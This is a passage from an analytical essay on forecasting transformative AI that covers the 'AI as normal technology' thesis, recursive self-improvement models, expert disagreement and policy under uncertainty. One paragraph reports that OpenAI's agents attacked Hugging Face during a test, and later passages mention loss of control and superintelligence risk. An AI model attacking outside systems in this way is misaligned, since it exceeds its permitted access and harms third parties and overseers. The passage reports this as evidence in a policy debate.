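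Some philosophers doubt that transformative AI is even possible. John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough to produce real understanding, and that understanding may depend on biology. His argument has limited bearing on forecasts of disruption, because a law firm that can replace its junior lawyers with software probably won't base that decision on whether the software understands the contracts.

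### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes of 2024, think the path matters a great deal. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI's economic effects will take decades because people and organisations change slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, expects the label to cause "constructive misinterpretation".

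Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, and people adopt the product and adapt their work to it.

Suppose researchers need two years to develop a capability, companies need three more to build a reliable product, and customers need another fifteen to reorganise their work around it. Doubling the speed of research would shorten the total only from twenty years to nineteen.

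Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. They think every link gives people a chance to influence the result, so they worry less about how fast capabilities grow. They expect this to hold even if AI starts to improve itself.

The record supports treating the invention of transformative AI and its effects as separate stages, since forecasters have generally predicted inventions better than their effects. It also supports forecasts that AI will take decades to come into wide use, since cars, mobile phones and factory motors each took between about 17 and 36 years to do so in the United States.

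Critics answer that AI may spread faster because it could supply its own complementary inventions. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might plan the new layout, write the software and train the staff. Sarma and colleagues describe this as the central argument for rapid adoption, and add that present data can't settle the question. ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months is weak evidence that companies will adopt AI quickly, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company. Even a very capable system would still need managers to approve its plan and regulators to allow it.

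*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, raises a different objection, that a change can come slowly and still be unlike any earlier one. This seems right. If AI took forty years to become better than people at every job, it would have spread at a normal speed but left society in an unprecedented position. The critique also suggests that people like the original essay mainly because they want it to be true, but their reasons for liking it have no bearing on whether it is true.

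Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal doesn't need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they rely on slow adoption in their argument about jobs, but on society's ability to defend itself in their argument about misuse.

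Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in their guide that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a way onto the internet is a kind of deployment. But then deployment can begin inside the laboratory, and society would lose much of the time they expect it to have.

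### Whether AI belongs in the same reference class

Comparing AI with electricity, cars and phones assumes that it belongs in the same reference class. Some people think it soon won't. Earlier machines did a limited range of tasks, so workers could move to other tasks, and people still had to invent the next machine. AI that could do most kinds of work, including research, would leave workers with fewer tasks to move to and could invent its own successors. Errors about the direction of change would then matter less, because someone who expected AI to transform law before medicine would be wrong only about the order.

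*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay, predicts that the effective workforces of the leading American AI companies will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Most of these workers would be AI agents working on better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls AI that can build itself "a major development in the history of technology". Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in this view, but it also warns that people might lose control of such systems.

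The computer scientist Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, replies that history contains no true singularity. He lists seven great changes: writing, printing, the Black Death, the exchange of crops and diseases after Columbus reached America, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He argues that new institutions eventually brought each one under control.

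Seven cases can't rule out an exception. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, gives a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or 11%, that the eighth breaks the pattern. A change can also fit the pattern and still be a catastrophe for the people who live through it. Among the seven cases, the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and diseases from Europe killed most of the native population of the Americas.

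Makrehchi himself thinks AI could be ordinary in its typical effects and still carry extreme risks. He proposes five tests of whether it is leaving the pattern, which the evidence so far answers roughly like this:

| Test | AI still fits the pattern if | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends keep predicting performance | Mostly, though Anthropic's internal data suggest a speed-up |
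| Self-improvement | People still oversee improvements to AI | Yes, but AI does a growing share of the work |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Unclear; OpenAI missed warnings before the July attack |
| Resources | Computing, energy and data remain scarce | Yes, especially memory chips and electricity |
| Adjustment | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Total employment has changed little so far |

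AI still passes most of these tests. But each test detects a break only after it has begun, so passing them today is weak evidence about 2030.

Even if AI could eventually do everything, it would still matter which abilities came first. If a government prepared to retrain lorry drivers but programmers lost their jobs first, its plans would help the wrong people. The order also affects safety, because AI that becomes good at hacking before it becomes good at repairing software is more dangerous than the reverse.

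### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because improvements can become harder to find even as AI improves AI research.

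Their model follows *algorithmic efficiency*, which is high when developers need little computing power to reach a given level of capability. The computing needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself, without extra people or chips, if:

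a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Here *a* is the direct effect of past improvements on the rate of new ones, *b* is the effect of efficiency on capability, and *c* is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements.

With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.8. Each time efficiency doubles, researchers find improvements 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. Because that is less than double, efficiency's percentage growth rate falls to 87% of its previous value, and growth keeps slowing. If better models raise c to 1.3, the total becomes 1.05, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 3.5%.

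Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate roughly whether AI progress can now sustain its own acceleration. That would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the feedback from AI to AI research isn't yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

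Both numbers are uncertain. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and such reports can be wrong. In the 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down. Two of the economists also called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026).

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up progress considerably, because companies keep adding chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast.

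Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop. Researchers may still have to decide which ideas are worth trying, and even experiments that an agent designs quickly need chips to run. Whatever AI can't speed up would then limit the pace of research, as it does in radiology and programming. Companies could also run short of good data or of computing power for training. The two economists don't think the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

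*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common view that AI has so far found only the easy improvements. It compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the lower branches, it soon strips them, and the harvest then depends on people again until somebody builds a taller robot. A burst of discoveries by a new model may therefore be a one-off gain.

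Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as making AI code run faster, from *broad* ones that are useful across the economy. The loop can speed up with narrow capabilities alone. AI could then improve very quickly at AI research while its usefulness in hospitals or on building sites grew at the old pace. Expecting imminent change everywhere because of that acceleration would be a direction error.

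### What a middling record justifies

Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and that critics can't dismiss this possibility just because past futurists were often wrong. Forecasts of transformative AI might turn out like Asimov's, about half of which came true, or like Heinlein's, which were mostly poor. He thinks the chance is high enough to take the idea seriously in either case.

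He also expects today's AI forecasts to be better than the novelists' casual remarks. Forecasters now survey hundreds of researchers, and staff at Open Philanthropy spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves to state probabilities accurately.

The best-known of those reports only partly supports this, because the extra work made its reasoning easier to check but didn't produce a stable date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when computers could match the human brain's computing power and used this to forecast AGI, giving a median date of about 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to such inputs move the forecast by decades. Later analyses with newer data gave dates around 2030.

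Applying the novelists' hit rate to AI is also problematic because most of their predictions were about particular devices or missions, and they were less accurate about effects on the economy or culture. A forecast that AI will match the industrial revolution is mainly about such effects, so Heinlein's record on his difficult predictions (1 right out of 17) may be a fairer guide than Asimov's overall record.

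One in 17 is about 6%, still a large chance for a change of that size. People buy fire insurance against much smaller risks. But the same reasoning applies to many other forecasts. If a government had 50 warnings of upheaval, each with a 6% chance, it should expect about 3 to come true and couldn't afford to prepare fully for all 50. Karnofsky's argument therefore justifies studying transformative AI and taking cheap precautions, but expensive precautions would require evidence specific to AI, such as the recent growth in capabilities.

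### Different views of history

Fisher and Severini think the experts disagree mainly about history, and only partly about technical facts. They divide the experts into *transformationalists*, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and *skeptics*, who doubt that AI can or will do so. Each camp includes people who are certain and people who speak only of probabilities. The two camps disagree about whether a machine can be truly intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.

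The long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis shows how hard the third question can be. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, with each new technology taking over as the last one levels off. Modis sees the early part of an S-curve, which grows quickly at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. On the usual S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

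r × (1 − y / K)

where y is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the rate at the start. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is only 5% slower than on an exponential curve, too small a difference to detect in most historical data. Both men can therefore fit the same past and forecast very different futures.

Choosing the S-curve doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In 2005 Modis used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

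Surveys of experts may also reflect these assumptions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on polls of AI researchers, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Many of them may already have believed that a singularity was approaching, so their answers may partly have reflected the theory that the polls were supposed to check.

Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. This fits Fisher and Severini's account. More data alone may not resolve the disagreement.

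But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that none of their three questions is open to scientific proof. The third asks whether innovations come faster than the obstacles to them, which is close to what Cunningham and colleagues try to measure. Researchers already have an answer for many industries. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so firms and governments must increase research effort by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress steady. Similar measurements for AI are still crude, but better data from AI companies could show whether it is an exception.

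Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and states that think it is inevitable will race to build it first. Belief in the flying car, however, was not enough to bring it about.

### Acting when the direction may be wrong

Anyone making decisions about a new technology faces *Collingridge's dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, governments can easily change the technology's course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and firms depend on it that control is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which considered dust from unpaved roads the most serious problem with the motor car.

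Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse, and to look for mistakes early. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar aim in arguing for *resilience*, the ability to withstand many kinds of harm. They argue that stopping dangerous AI from spreading relies on a single barrier, so that approach fails if somebody gets past it. Resilience spreads defences across society. They warn that governments that don't invest in it may later feel forced into harsher, less effective measures.

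Sarma and colleagues add that governments should decide in advance which events would make them rethink their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. Both are hard to observe. METR's time-horizon tests became unreliable above 16 hours, so AI could complete such projects before anyone could confirm it. Only AI companies can measure AI's share of their research, so Sarma and colleagues want them to monitor it in a standard way. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how many of their technical advances come from AI.

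Monitoring works best for harms that appear gradually and that people can undo. A government can wait until it sees high electricity bills or a fall in graduate hiring before it responds, but it can't wait for an engineered pandemic. For uses of AI that could cause such extreme harm, Makrehchi recommends putting safeguards in place beforehand: capability limits, independent audits, gradual release and a way to switch systems off.

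Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want an international ban on building superintelligence. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether society would survive the first serious AI failure. A policy of resilience depends on people recovering and learning from mistakes, which would be impossible if the first superintelligence killed everyone. But if that outcome is very unlikely, a worldwide ban would give up a great deal for little benefit.

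For less extreme risks, governments can combine specific precautions with general preparation. Suppose a named harm has a 5% chance of occurring, unnamed harms have a total chance of 10%, and any of them would cost society 100 units. A specific precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the named risk saves 2.5 units on average. General preparation that costs 3 units and reduces the damage from any harm by 30% then saves another 3.75. Both save more than they cost. General preparation would save less than it costs if forecasters had already named nearly every important harm, but the omissions from Ogburn's 1937 report and from the 2018 list of malicious uses suggest that they miss quite a few.

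Some precautions against a predicted risk also work when the forecast is partly wrong. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. The check could stop a novice using a chatbot, the danger people have warned about since 2023, and it could also stop a trained biologist who has never used one.
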